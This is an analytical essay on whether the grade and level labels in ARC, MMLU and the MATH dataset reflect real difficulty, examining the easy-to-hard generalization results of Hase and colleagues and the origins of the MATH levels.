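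The choice of shared questions also affects how large the differences between grades appear. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, built three scales from the same mathematics test for grades 3 to 7. One linked each pair of grades through questions from the higher grade, one through questions from the lower grade, and one through a mixture. The differences between grades looked much larger on the scale that used higher-grade questions. This is probably because fourth graders have been taught the fourth-grade topics and third graders have not, whereas both have been taught the third-grade topics. Student and colleagues caution that scores linked through higher-grade questions may be less comparable across grades, so the larger differences are not necessarily more accurate.

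Some test questions shared across grades don't get easier for older pupils. Briggs and Dadey (2015) study these questions in *Making Sense of Common Test Items That Do Not Get Easier*. Forgetting could be one cause, since a child who learned the names of the cloud types in third grade and never used them again may do worse on them in fifth.

These findings partly support grade labels. Overall test scores mix old and new topics, so they probably understate how well a fourth-grade question separates fourth graders from third graders who haven't had the lesson. But that separation depends on when the topic is taught, and a language model doesn't learn topics in grade order. Its training text mixes third-grade and eighth-grade science, so the fact that schools teach one topic five years after another gives little reason to expect the later one to be harder for the model. There is more reason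 to expect this when a later topic builds on an earlier one, as algebra builds on arithmetic, but many topics in school science don't build on each other. For example, a pupil can learn what a barometer measures without having learned how plants make food.

### Education levels in MMLU

ARC's questions stop at ninth grade, so researchers who want harder questions labeled by education level often use MMLU. Of its 57 subjects, 25 have a level in their name.

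| Level | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Elementary | mathematics |
| High school | biology, chemistry, computer science, European history, geography, government and politics, macroeconomics, mathematics, microeconomics, physics, psychology, statistics, US history, world history |
| College | biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics, medicine, physics |
| Professional | accounting, law, medicine, psychology |

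The other 32 subjects, such as nutrition, world religions and abstract algebra, have no level label, but they can still be difficult. Abstract algebra is a university subject, and one sample question asks when a certain ring of polynomials over a three-element field is itself a field.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, university students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. High School Psychology, for example, has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, and Professional Psychology uses practice questions for the licensing exam for American psychologists. Professional Medicine uses questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and College Mathematics has questions like those on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) mathematics test. Other questions come from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press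 books.

These sources make the names of the levels somewhat misleading. Advanced Placement courses teach college-level material to high school pupils, who can often get college credit for a good exam result, so "high school" can mean the first year of college. The GRE mathematics test is for people applying to graduate school, usually near the end of a degree, so "college" can mean the final year. The level describes the candidates' stage of education, and Advanced Placement candidates are an unusually ambitious group.

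A single MMLU subject can contain questions of very different difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues show two examples from High School Mathematics. One asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The answer is 76, which a careful ten-year-old could work out. The other asks for the sum of the powers of the imaginary number i from the first to the 259th. A student has to know what i is and notice that every four consecutive powers add up to zero, which leaves i + i² + i³ = −1. An experiment that trains on "high school" questions and tests on "college" ones would treat these two questions as equally easy.

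The levels also cover different subjects. Fourteen subjects are at high school level, including three kinds of history, but the six college subjects are all in science, computing, mathematics or medicine. A model that is good at history and bad at calculation would therefore do better on the high school subjects than on the college ones, even if the level made no difference. Hase and colleagues compare only the five subjects that appear at both levels (biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics), which removes the most obvious source of bias. Mathematics is the only subject with three levels, and no subject has all four.

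There is little information about how well people do at each level. Hendrycks and colleagues report that candidates at the 95th percentile get about 87% on the medical licensing exam, and they made educated guesses of the 95th-percentile score for exams where it wasn't available.

### Whether models follow the order

Hendrycks and colleagues reported an early case of a language model scoring higher in college subjects than in an elementary one. They gave the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, up to five solved questions from a subject before asking it a new one. It answered 29.9% of questions correctly in Elementary Mathematics, 35.0% in College Mathematics and 47.4% in College Medicine. They describe this as learning "in a pedagogically unusual order".

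A typical elementary question is how to find the number of teams if 30 basketball players form teams of five. One college question is which of three statements about the square of a two-by-two matrix must be true. Almost everyone who could answer the college question could also answer the elementary one.

GPT-3 was close to guessing on both the elementary and the college mathematics questions. If it knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, with a 25% chance of being right each time, its scores correspond to knowing about 7% of the elementary answers and 13% of the college ones. Chance could also explain the gap between the scores. On a test of 100 questions, the minimum for a subject in MMLU, a score of 35% has a standard error of almost five points, about the size of the gap. Unlike a person, GPT-3 clearly did no better on the elementary questions, but there is little evidence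 that it was better at college mathematics.

GPT-3's score in College Medicine is too high for chance to explain, but College Medicine and Elementary Mathematics test different skills. A model can learn most of what College Medicine tests, such as introductory biochemistry, from reading. Elementary Mathematics requires calculation, which GPT-3 did badly at every level. Nine of its ten worst subjects were technical ones that emphasize mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it could state the standard rule for the order of operations in arithmetic but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Its lowest score was 26% in College Chemistry, 21 points below its score in College Medicine, although both subjects are labeled as college level. The level in a subject's name predicted GPT-3's scores much less well than the kind of work the questions required.

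Later results fit the expected order better. Hase and colleagues, who mainly used the 2023 model Llama 2 70B, report that accuracy was lower on harder questions under every measure of hardness they tried, including ARC's grades and MMLU's division between high school and college. This is compatible with the GPT-3 finding for two reasons. Llama 2 was a stronger model than GPT-3, so fewer of its answers were guesses. Hase and colleagues also compared high school and college questions in the same five subjects, while the contrast between elementary mathematics and college medicine changes the subject along with the level.

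Average accuracy can fall from high school to college questions even if the two levels overlap heavily in difficulty, as long as the college questions are somewhat harder on the whole. The fall doesn't show that most college questions were harder for the model than most high school ones, or that the difference was as large for the model as it is for students. A study that reports a model's success on college questions therefore needs to list the subjects it used and give the model's results on high school questions in the same subjects. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the model did well on harder material or was tested on subjects that suited it.

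## Training on third-grade questions and testing on college questions

The main easy-to-hard experiment based on school grades and education levels is a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues. They found that a model shown ten third-grade science questions with their answers did almost as well on college questions as a model shown ten college questions. If that holds generally, people may need to write answer keys only for questions they find easy. But such an experiment can produce the same result if its labels barely separate easy questions from hard ones.

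### The split and the training methods

Hase and colleagues pooled ARC's Easy and Challenge sets, then treated questions from grades 3 to 5 as easy and those from grade 8 as hard. From MMLU they took the five subjects that have both high school and college versions, with 1,143 high school questions as the easy set and 603 college questions as the hard set.

They mainly tested Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, in the version trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions. They supplied the easy or hard data in three ways:

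- **Prompting.** Ten questions with their correct answers came before the test question. All four options were visible, and the model's answer was the option whose text it gave the highest probability.
- **A linear classifier.** The model itself stayed unchanged. For each option, the researchers recorded the model's internal state z (a long list of numbers) after it had read the question and that option. They then fitted a list of weights w so that the score w·z was highest for correct options.
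- **Light fine-tuning.** A method called QLoRA trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones alone.

The last two methods used 160 training questions. Hase and colleagues would have preferred more, but the easy and hard training sets had to be the same size, and using many more college questions for training would have left too few for testing. They repeated each experiment with five random selections of training questions and averaged the results.

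### How the supervision gap recovered behaves

Written as a formula, with every accuracy measured on hard questions, the SGR is:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

"Unsupervised" is the model's accuracy without examples (the floor), and "Hard" is its accuracy after hard examples (the ceiling). Suppose a test has 600 college questions, and the model answers 300 correctly without examples and 306 after hard ones, so the ceiling is one percentage point above the floor. If the model answers 303 correctly after easy examples, the SGR is 50%. The SGR is 150% if it answers 309 correctly and −50% if it answers 297, so a difference of six questions changes the SGR by 100 percentage points.

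Hase and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2 on the college questions and found an SGR of 109% for the model with 7 billion parameters, 75% for the one with 13 billion and 97% for the one with 70 billion. This variation is not worth interpreting, because each model's accuracy with easy examples was within 0.4 points of its accuracy with hard examples. For the 13-billion model, an SGR of 75% means that the difference was a quarter of the gain from hard examples, so that gain was at most about 1.6 points, or ten questions.

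### Results on ARC and MMLU

In a presentation of the study, Hase and colleagues report that Llama 2 70B scored 83.1% on the eighth-grade ARC questions with no examples in the prompt, 89.7% with ten easy examples and 89.9% with ten hard ones. Examples from grades 6 and 7 also gave 89.9%. Adding examples therefore raised the score by 6.6 to 6.8 percentage points, and the grade they came from made almost no difference.

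The study also covered two datasets without grade labels. StrategyQA has yes/no trivia questions that require several facts, and GSM8k has arithmetic word problems. In both, the label was the number of reasoning steps in a human-written solution. The table gives the SGR for prompting under all six labels, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset and label | Easy | Hard | SGR (%) | 95% interval (%) |
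|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 3–5 | 8 | 96 | 86 to 106 |
| ARC, expert difficulty rating | 1 | 3 | 98 | 62 to 134 |
| ARC, cognitive skill | 1–2 | 4–5 | 100 | 80 to 120 |
| MMLU, education level | High school | College | 97 | 38 to 156 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 1–2 | 4–5 | 72 | −21 to 165 |
| GSM8k, reasoning steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 79 | 19 to 139 |

Hase and colleagues summarize these results as an SGR between 70% and 100%. That range covers the six estimates but not the uncertainty in each. For ARC's grades, the data rule out an SGR much below 86%. For MMLU's college questions, the data are compatible with easy examples providing anywhere from about 40% to 150% of the benefit of hard ones. Adding the high school questions to the test narrows the MMLU interval to between 73% and 127%, but most of the test questions are then not hard.

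With light fine-tuning, the SGR also stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA. GSM8k was the exception. Even with prompting, the model solved 28.2% of the hardest problems after hard examples and 23.7% after easy ones. The SGR of 79% understates this noticeable loss because the model solved so few problems without examples that almost any prompt recovered most of the gap.

The widest difference in difficulty was between the third-grade science questions from ARC, used for training, and the college questions from MMLU, used for testing.

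| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on college questions (%) | SGR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 0 |
| Third grade (ARC) | 51.3 | 57 |
| Eighth grade (ARC) | 52.2 | 74 |
| High school (MMLU) | 53.5 | 97 |
| College (MMLU) | 53.6 | 100 |

The SGR falls steeply as the examples get easier, but accuracy changes little. Accuracy was 0.9 points higher with eighth-grade examples than with third-grade ones, a difference of about five of the 603 questions. Hase and colleagues say only that performance "may begin to decline" when the gap in difficulty is large enough. The decline is more believable because it also appeared when they ran the same test on the chat version of Llama 2 70B and two other large open models, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-72B. In all four models, accuracy with third-grade examples was 0.3 to 1.1 points lower than with eighth-grade examples and 3.0 to 5.3 points higher than with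 no examples.

Moving from high school to eighth-grade examples also changes the dataset. ARC contains school science and no computer science or advanced mathematics, so its questions differ from the college ones in subject and style as well as level. Some of the fall from 97% to 74% may not be due to difficulty. The comparison between third and eighth grade isolates difficulty better because both sets of examples come from ARC.

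### When hard data costs more or contains more errors

The main experiment uses equal numbers of easy and hard questions, all correctly labeled. In practice, hard questions take longer to label, and people get more of them wrong. Hase and colleagues therefore tested whether training on easy questions could work better even when the only goal is to answer hard ones.

The cost experiment compared linear classifiers trained on easy and hard questions with the same total labeling cost, on the assumption that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one. Training sets ranged from 10 to 320 questions, with 40 easy questions compared against 20 hard ones, for example. More often than not, the classifier trained on easy data did better on the hard test. In two settings, ARC's cognitive skill label and StrategyQA's reasoning steps, hard data eventually did as well or better as the sets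 grew.

The label-noise experiment used the high school and college questions from MMLU. Hase and colleagues put wrong answers in the training data, twice as often for college questions as for high school questions. Training on high school questions gave better results on college questions than training on college questions did once 10% of the high school answers and 20% of the college answers were wrong.

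The assumed ratios are plausible but have little direct support. For costs, Hase and colleagues point out that MMLU has about twice as many high school questions as college questions in these subjects. That difference reflects what MMLU's compilers found online at least as much as it reflects labeling costs. For errors, they compare estimated expert accuracy of 89.8% on MMLU with at most 72% on GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. This comparison shows that experts make many more mistakes on some hard material, but it is between two datasets rather than between the high school and college questions in one dataset.

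Both results follow almost directly from the main finding. If easy and hard data work equally well when their size and quality are equal, then easy data will work better when the hard data is smaller or has more errors. The experiments show how large these differences have to be, but they are not separate evidence that models generalize from easy to hard questions. People's real mistakes may also be more harmful than the simulated ones. If experts share a misconception, their wrong answers will follow a pattern, which a model can learn more easily than scattered errors.

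### Drawing out knowledge or teaching the format

Ten questions about third-grade science can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues propose that the model already learned much of the relevant material from its original training text, and that the examples draw it out. That text includes correct answers, common mistakes and jokes, and a question alone doesn't determine which of these should come next. A run of correctly answered questions indicates that the next answer should be correct too. Hase and colleagues suggest that models may represent whether a statement is true in much the same way for easy and hard material. If so, easy examples would indicate that a correct answer should follow as effectively as hard ones.

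The scores fit this explanation. Llama 2 70B answered 48.3% of the college questions correctly with no examples, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best prompt added only 5.3 points, or about 32 questions. Ten examples in a prompt also worked better than light fine-tuning on 160 questions, scoring 56.8% against 52.8% when training and test questions came from all levels of the MMLU subjects. If the model had been learning science from the examples, we would expect fine-tuning to score higher.

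The ceiling comes from a model trained on at most 160 college questions, which is enough to draw out knowledge but probably not to teach much of it. Training on tens of thousands of college questions might teach the model things that no number of third-grade questions could, which would raise the ceiling and lower the SGR. A high SGR in this experiment shows that easy and hard examples are about equally good at drawing out what the model already knows.

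That could still be enough for oversight. In their presentation, Hase and colleagues say they aim to elicit knowledge that they suspect a model has but that they lack, and remark that they couldn't have labelled MMLU themselves. A supervisor in that position would benefit from a method for eliciting that knowledge.

Alternatively, the examples may teach only the format of the task. A model that has never been trained to answer exam questions may lose points because it doesn't treat the four options as a closed list or predicts some other kind of text after the word "Answer". Examples of any difficulty would fix this, and the SGR would be close to 100% even though the model had generalized nothing about science.

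Format clearly affects some of the results. Llama 2 70B solved 4.8% of all GSM8k problems without examples and 56.2% with eight. Eight worked solutions can't have taught it arithmetic, so most of the increase presumably came from showing it how to set out a solution and state the answer.

Hase and colleagues tested the format explanation with questions so simple that they have almost no content. They used ChatGPT to write 50 multiple-choice questions for use with MMLU and 40 yes/no questions for use with StrategyQA. Two examples are which item is usually yellow (cheese, apple, carrot or bread) and whether the sky is green when it is sunny. The researchers put these questions before the hard ones and compared the results with those from real easy and hard examples, using Llama 2 70B and Mixtral-8x7B.

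If format were all that mattered, every prompt in the right format should have worked equally well. The prompts did not. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the best set of examples was better than the others by a statistically significant margin. On StrategyQA, the hard examples didn't help Llama 2 70B at all, although they were in the correct format. (The model gave its answer directly in this test, without writing out any reasoning.)

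That rules out format as the whole explanation, but it leaves open how much of the gain comes from format rather than content. The argument is also in tension with the main result. Hase and colleagues reject the format explanation because performance varies with the difficulty of the examples, yet they say the way knowledge is drawn out is largely unaffected by difficulty. Both statements can be true if the variation is small, but then the part of the gain that format can't explain may be small too.

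### Test questions in the training text

Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had memorized answers to the test questions, so they recommend that later studies use private questions or questions written after a model's training text was collected.

Memorized answers wouldn't necessarily distort the SGR. If the model can reproduce an answer with or without examples, all three versions get that question right, and the question adds nothing to either difference in the formula. But if the model reproduces a memorized answer only after seeing some examples, easy and hard examples might work equally well. The SGR would then approach 100% because the model had already seen the answers to the hard test.

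Memorization is hard to separate from the explanation that Hase and colleagues favour, that the model already has the knowledge it needs, because a memorized answer is also knowledge the model already has. The difference matters for problems that people can't solve, because a model might have learned enough physics to solve a new problem but can't have memorized a solution that nobody has written.

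### How a weak label imitates generalization

If a coin toss had decided whether each question was labelled "easy" or "hard", the two training sets would be random samples of the same questions and, on average, equally useful. The SGR would then be about 100% for any model that benefits from examples, even one that can't generalize from easy questions to hard ones. An SGR near 100% can therefore mean either that the labels separate easy questions from hard ones and the model generalizes well, or that the labels barely separate them and the experiment doesn't test generalization.

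The high school and college labels are meaningful, but the two sets of questions can still overlap a lot in difficulty. With high school examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B answered 58.0% of the high school questions and 53.5% of the college questions correctly. To illustrate what this 4.5-point difference could mean, suppose there are only two kinds of question, simple ones that the model answers correctly 80% of the time and difficult ones that it answers correctly 30% of the time (both rates are invented). Then 44% of the high school questions and 53% of the college questions would be difficult.

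An SGR within the reported range of 70% to 100% is possible even in the worst case for generalization, where only difficult examples help on the college test. A prompt of ten high school questions contains 4.4 difficult ones on average, and a prompt of ten college questions contains 5.3. If each difficult example helps equally, the SGR is 4.4/5.3, or 83%. If one difficult example gives the full benefit, the SGR is above 99%, because the chance that ten high school questions include no difficult one is 0.56¹⁰, or 0.3%.

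The calculation shows only that the explanation is possible. If the model's accuracies on the two kinds of question were closer, say 65% and 50%, the same scores would imply that the labels separated the two kinds much better (47% difficult questions against 77%), and the first of the two SGRs would fall to 61%.

Hase and colleagues' main evidence against the weak-label explanation is that accuracy fell on harder questions under every label. Without examples, Llama 2 70B scored 88.9% on ARC questions from grades 3 to 5 and 83.1% on those from grade 8. On MMLU it scored 52.2% at high school level and 48.3% at college level. Random labels would not produce such consistent declines, but with differences of only four to six points, the levels could still overlap a great deal in difficulty.

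A seventh measure of difficulty provides better evidence because it separated the questions much more sharply. Hase and colleagues counted a question as hard if four smaller models, of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, gave its correct answer a low probability. On the ARC questions that were hardest by this measure, Llama 2 70B scored 71.9% without examples, 83.7% with ten easy examples and 86.4% with ten hard ones, for an SGR of 81%. The corresponding MMLU scores were 37.4%, 48.1% and 46.6%, so easy examples were slightly better. The model therefore generalized across a substantial difference in difficulty, and weak labels can't fully explain the other results.

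Two things weaken this evidence. The smaller models had no examples either when they produced these ratings, so the measure selects questions that such models miss without examples. Any example may help on many of those questions, much as ARC's Challenge set was unusually hard for the two programs that defined it. The measure also isn't based on people, so it bears less directly on oversight.

The test with third-grade examples avoids the problem of overlap more directly, because very few third-grade questions can be as hard as a typical college question. The model still gained three points from third-grade examples, 57% of its gain from college examples. Overlap between the labels can hardly explain that gain, though a better grasp of the format might explain some of it. The SGR of 57% was much lower than the 97% for high school examples. Unless the change of dataset caused this difference,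 it suggests that the 97% was so high partly because high school and college questions are fairly close in difficulty.

These results support a narrower claim than the headline. In 2023 models, easy examples drew out much of the knowledge that an equal number of hard examples did. There is good evidence that they drew out nearly all of it when difficulty was measured by ARC's grades, but those questions differ only modestly in difficulty. For the college questions, the results are too uncertain to tell whether they did.

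### Later models

Hase and colleagues conclude that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought. In a blog post about the study, *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, Hase (2024) expects easy data to remain about as good as hard data in settings like these as models become more capable, because the results were similar for models between 7 and 70 billion parameters. He bases this on three sizes of a single model family. All three models are now old, and one gave an unreliable SGR.

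Nobody appears to have published a replication that uses models from 2025 or 2026 and sorts questions by grade or education level. The closest later test, by Kordi and colleagues, found that generalization across difficulty was often limited in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, but it sorted questions by how models had answered them.

Repeating the original experiment on a current model would probably not resolve the question. Most current models have been trained extensively to follow instructions and answer questions, so ten examples help them less than they helped a model that only continued text. Scores on ARC are also so close to the maximum that the SGR would be too unstable to use. A useful replication would need questions that current models often get wrong, with education levels far enough apart that the easy and hard sets hardly overlap.

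## MATH Levels 1 to 5: contest problems marked within each subject

Unlike MMLU, MATH gives each problem its own level, from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes its 12,500 problems as coming from American high school contests. These include the AMC 10 and AMC 12, named after the highest school grade that may enter, and the AIME, a harder exam for pupils who did well on either. The training set has 7,500 problems and the test set has 5,000. Each problem has a worked solution and one final answer that a program can mark. Each also belongs to one of seven subjects: Prealgebra, Algebra, Number Theory, Counting and Probability, Geometry, Intermediate Algebra or Precalculus.

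### Where the levels came from

Hendrycks and colleagues explain the levels only with the phrase "following AoPS". AoPS is Art of Problem Solving, an American company that teaches mathematics to keen students and prepares them for contests. The phrase could mean that the researchers copied a level AoPS had already given each problem, or that they converted some other AoPS rating into five steps. AoPS does not appear to have published an explanation of Levels 1 to 5.

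The most likely source is Alcumus, the free practice system run by Art of Problem Solving (AoPS). In January 2025, AoPS sent a takedown notice for a copy of MATH to Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets (Art of Problem Solving, 2025). AoPS had compared the two collections with a program and found that more than 10,000 of the 12,500 problems in MATH matched Alcumus problems almost word for word. It suspected that many of the others also came from Alcumus. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* now carries a message that access to that copy is disabled.

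The notice gives only one side of a copyright dispute, and Hendrycks and colleagues credit the problems to the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the AMC and AIME. But the matching problems and solutions that AoPS quotes are hard to explain as coincidence. MATH is usually described as a set of contest problems, but according to the notice, AoPS staff wrote some of the problems in Alcumus, so nobody could have based the levels of those problems on a contest.

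AoPS has explained how Alcumus estimates difficulty. According to Art of Problem Solving's *Alcumus*, an article on the company's blog, every student and every problem has a hidden score, and the system predicts the student's chance of success from the difference:

Probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(problem score − student score))

A student whose score equals the problem's has a 50% chance of solving it, and a student one point above the problem has a 73% chance. The system adjusts both scores as students answer, much as chess ratings change after each game. The article's example covers a single topic, geometric probability. An imaginary student has a 97% chance of solving the easiest problem, about a spinner, and a 4% chance of solving the hardest, about three people who arrive at a meeting at random times. By the formula, those two problems are about 6.7 points apart.

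MATH's five levels might be bands of these scores, in which case they would be based on records of real students' answers, unlike ARC's grades and MMLU's education levels. This is only a guess, since the blog article doesn't mention five levels and the takedown notice quotes no difficulty scores from Alcumus. The *Alcumus* page on AoPS Wiki, the company's public wiki, lists rewards for solving a "Level 22" and a "Level 25" problem, so Alcumus also has a finer set of levels. Nothing public shows how either the scores or the finer levels might correspond to MATH's five.

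### A scale for each subject or one scale for all

Hendrycks and colleagues define the levels in two sentences that don't fit together well. They first assign Level 1 to "a subject's easiest problems for humans" and Level 5 to its hardest. This scale is relative, since a Level 1 problem in Precalculus only has to be easy for Precalculus. They then write that the first few problems of an AMC 8, the contest for pupils up to eighth grade, are often Level 1, while AIME problems are Level 5. This scale is absolute, since it ties the levels to particular contests.

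The two sentences are probably not both true, since every subject would need to contain problems as easy as the start of an AMC 8 and others as hard as the AIME. Precalculus covers topics such as vectors and trigonometry, which an AMC 8 doesn't test, so even its easiest problems require more schooling. Few AIME problems can be solved with Prealgebra alone, so the hardest Prealgebra problems probably come from easier contests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that Prealgebra is generally easier than Precalculus, which is consistent with the relative reading.

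The table shows five problems, shortened. AoPS quotes the Geometry and Precalculus problems in its notice, and the others come from two copies of MATH on Hugging Face.

| Subject | Level | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prealgebra | 5 | A rectangular picture frame is made of wood one inch wide. The wood covers 18 square inches, and one outer edge is 5 inches long. How long are the four inner edges together? | 14 inches |
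| Algebra | 2 | If f(x) = x + 1 and g(x) = x² + 3, what is f(g(2))? | 8 |
| Algebra | 4 | If a²b³ = 32/27 and a/b³ = 27/4, what is a + b? | 8/3 |
| Geometry | 4 | A 16-foot plank joins two points on the edge of a circular fountain, and a 10-foot plank runs from its midpoint to the centre. What is the fountain's area? | 164π square feet |
| Precalculus | 3 | Two vectors have lengths 3 and 4. What is the smallest possible value of their dot product? | −12 |

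Within Algebra, the levels look right. The Level 2 problem only requires substituting 2 into one formula and the result into another. The Level 4 problem requires a student to see that the second equation gives b³ in terms of a, substitute that into the first, and take a cube root.

The comparison between Prealgebra and Precalculus is less clear. In the picture frame problem, the opening is 3 inches in one direction and an unknown x in the other, so the area of the wood is 5(x + 2) − 3x. Setting this equal to 18 gives x = 4, and the inner edges add up to 14 inches. A bright twelve-year-old could find this answer, perhaps by trying a few sizes, but could not begin the vector problem without knowing what a dot product is. A student who has learned that needs only the fact that the dot product is smallest when the vectors point in opposite directions, and can answer −12 in a few seconds. The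 Prealgebra problem takes more work but less schooling, and it is marked two levels higher.

The fountain problem comes from the 2005 Chapter competition of MATHCOUNTS, the local round of a contest for middle school pupils. Its solution uses Pythagoras's theorem once (8² + 10² = 164) and the formula for the area of a circle. If the levels formed a single scale across subjects, it would be harder than the vector problem and only one level below the AIME.

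Researchers still often read the levels as absolute. *Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference* (2026), which tests whether formal definitions help small models with mathematics, calls Level 5 "expert" and Levels 3 and 4 "intermediate to competition-level". The leaderboard site CodeSOTA describes Level 5 problems as "AIME-level" and claims they stump most people. Some Level 5 problems probably do, but the picture-frame problem fits neither description well.

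The difference between the two readings matters for oversight. An experiment that trains on Levels 1 to 3 and tests on Levels 4 and 5 could have the vector problem in its easy training set and the picture frame problem in its hard test set, even though many more adults could check an answer to the picture frame problem. The relative scale does have the advantage that a researcher can compare Level 1 with Level 5 within one subject, whereas in MMLU a change of level often brings a change of subject.

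### How much Level 5 contains

The numbers of problems at Levels 1 to 5 are in a ratio of roughly 1:2:2:3:3, so slightly more than half of MATH is at Level 4 or 5. Level 5 has 1,324 of the 5,000 test problems, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The small size of Level 1 matters most in MATH-500, a widely used sample of 500 test problems, because only 43 of them are at that level.

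Level 5 is also the top of the scale, so it covers everything harder than Level 4. Epoch AI describes it as drawn from contests like the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME. An AIME has 15 problems that get harder towards the end. In an analysis of competition results, Epoch AI places the first three at 2 and the last two at 6 on a scale based on AoPS's separate 1 to 10 ratings for contests. MATH gives the same label to all fifteen, to the hardest AMC problems and, as the picture frame shows, to some problems that need only careful arithmetic.

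Epoch AI describes the problems in *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, its test made of unofficial AIME papers written by students, as harder than those in MATH Level 5. This makes sense as a statement about averages if many Level 5 problems are easier than a typical AIME problem, but not if Level 5 means "AIME-level", because the mock papers imitate the AIME.

Because Level 5 is the highest label, models with different abilities can get the same Level 5 score. If one model solves all of the easier half of the Level 5 problems and none of the harder half, and another solves half of each, both score 50%, although only the second solves any of the harder problems.

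### Six people and twenty problems

Hendrycks and colleagues did give some of the problems to people. They drew 20 at random from the test set and gave six university students one hour to solve them without a calculator. The scores were:

| Participant | Score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Does not like mathematics | 8 |
| Is ambivalent toward mathematics | 13 |
| Likes mathematics | 14 |
| Likes mathematics | 15 |
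| Had a perfect AMC 10 score and attended the USAMO, the American olympiad, several times | 18 |
| Won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18 |

The gold medallist's two mistakes were arithmetic slips. All six participants were studying computer science. Four were co-authors of the paper, and the other two were their friends or acquaintances. Hendrycks and colleagues present the exercise only as a rough comparison with human performance, but it does show that MATH is hard for able adults working at three minutes a problem and that people with more contest experience do better.

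The test in which six people answered 20 MATH problems doesn't test the levels, because Hendrycks and colleagues report only total scores. They print the questions without their levels, though the questions clearly vary in difficulty. One asks which number other than 15 has a square of 225, while another asks for the smallest possible value of a sum of two complicated square roots. Even a breakdown by level would have shown little, because 20 random problems would include about two from Level 1 and five from Level 5. The six people would have given only about a dozen answers at Level 1, all to the same two problems.

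An appendix to the paper has a chart captioned "Problems that are more difficult for humans are also more difficult for GPT-2". The chart compares GPT-2's accuracy with AoPS's difficulty levels, so the caption is correct only if those levels reflect how difficult the problems are for people.

Nobody appears to have published the share of people who solve MATH problems at each level, though AoPS presumably has the records to calculate it for Alcumus users. *AMC & AIME Problems by Difficulty*, from Po-Shen Loh's teaching platform LIVE, rates every AMC 8, AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME problem from people's attempts on the site. Someone could match those ratings to the MATH problems from these contests to check their levels, at least for the kind of student who practises there. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) tests models on mathematics questions whose difficulty was measured on a nationwide cohort, which avoids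 relying on people who chose to practise for contests.

### Model accuracy by level

In 2021, the largest GPT-2 model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters. It solved about 15% of Level 1 problems and about 4% of Level 5 problems, and averaged 6.9% across subjects. They estimated that if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that progress would require new methods.

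Scores rose quickly. CodeSOTA, whose figures are second-hand, lists five models from 2024, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B, with scores between 60% and 71% across all levels of MATH-500. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to reason, reports that a model trained with its full method solved 86.0% of Level 1 problems, 33.6% of Level 5 problems and 61.4% overall. That model's accuracy was still more than 50 percentage points higher on the problems labelled easiest than on those labelled hardest.

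Differences between models at a single level need more caution because they can amount to only a couple of problems. The percentages in that study are consistent with a test on MATH-500, which has 43 Level 1 problems. The Level 1 score rose from 81.4% before training to 86.0% after, or from 35 problems to 37. At Level 5, the full method scored 33.6%, slightly below the 35.1% of a variant that skipped one stage of training, which is also a difference of about two problems.

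*Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference* warns that its Level 1 results may be unreliable because they come from only 43 problems. It is less cautious about Level 5, where adding formal definitions to the prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 3.7 points and lowered that of Gemma2-9B by 3.0. The paper calls this a "specialization paradox" and suggests that the definitions may conflict with what a specialized model has already learned. But MATH-500 has only about 130 Level 5 problems, so Qwen gained about five correct answers and Gemma lost about four, changes that chance could easily explain.

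Even Level 5 is almost certainly too easy for the strongest models now. Epoch AI originally tested models only on Level 5 because they had not yet saturated it. Epoch's page is undated, but it used a September 2024 version of Gemini to mark the answers, so the decision probably dates from about the end of that year. In a later analysis of contests held in 2025, Epoch found that several models scored above 95% on every group of AIME problems except the last two in each exam. GPT-5 scored 69% on those and solved each at least once in four attempts.

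Epoch used only contests from 2025 so that the models were unlikely to have seen the problems. MATH's problems and solutions have been public for years, so a model may have memorized some of the answers. A model that can solve nearly all of a new AIME should also be able to solve nearly all of Level 5, but this is an inference from AIME results, because published scores by MATH level are scarce for the newest models. Level 5 is still useful for comparing small models, or models that answer without much reasoning, but not for determining which of two leading models is better at mathematics.

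### What the order gets right

On average, models are less accurate on higher-level problems. Hendrycks and colleagues found this in 2021, and the 2026 results show the same pattern, with much better performance overall. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a simple predictor, known as a probe, to estimate a problem's difficulty from a model's internal state. The probe was trained on a different mathematics dataset, but on MATH-500 its average estimate rose at every step from Level 1 to Level 5 for all three models tested. The estimates also followed the levels within each of the seven subjects, where we would expect the levels to work best if they are relative to the subject.

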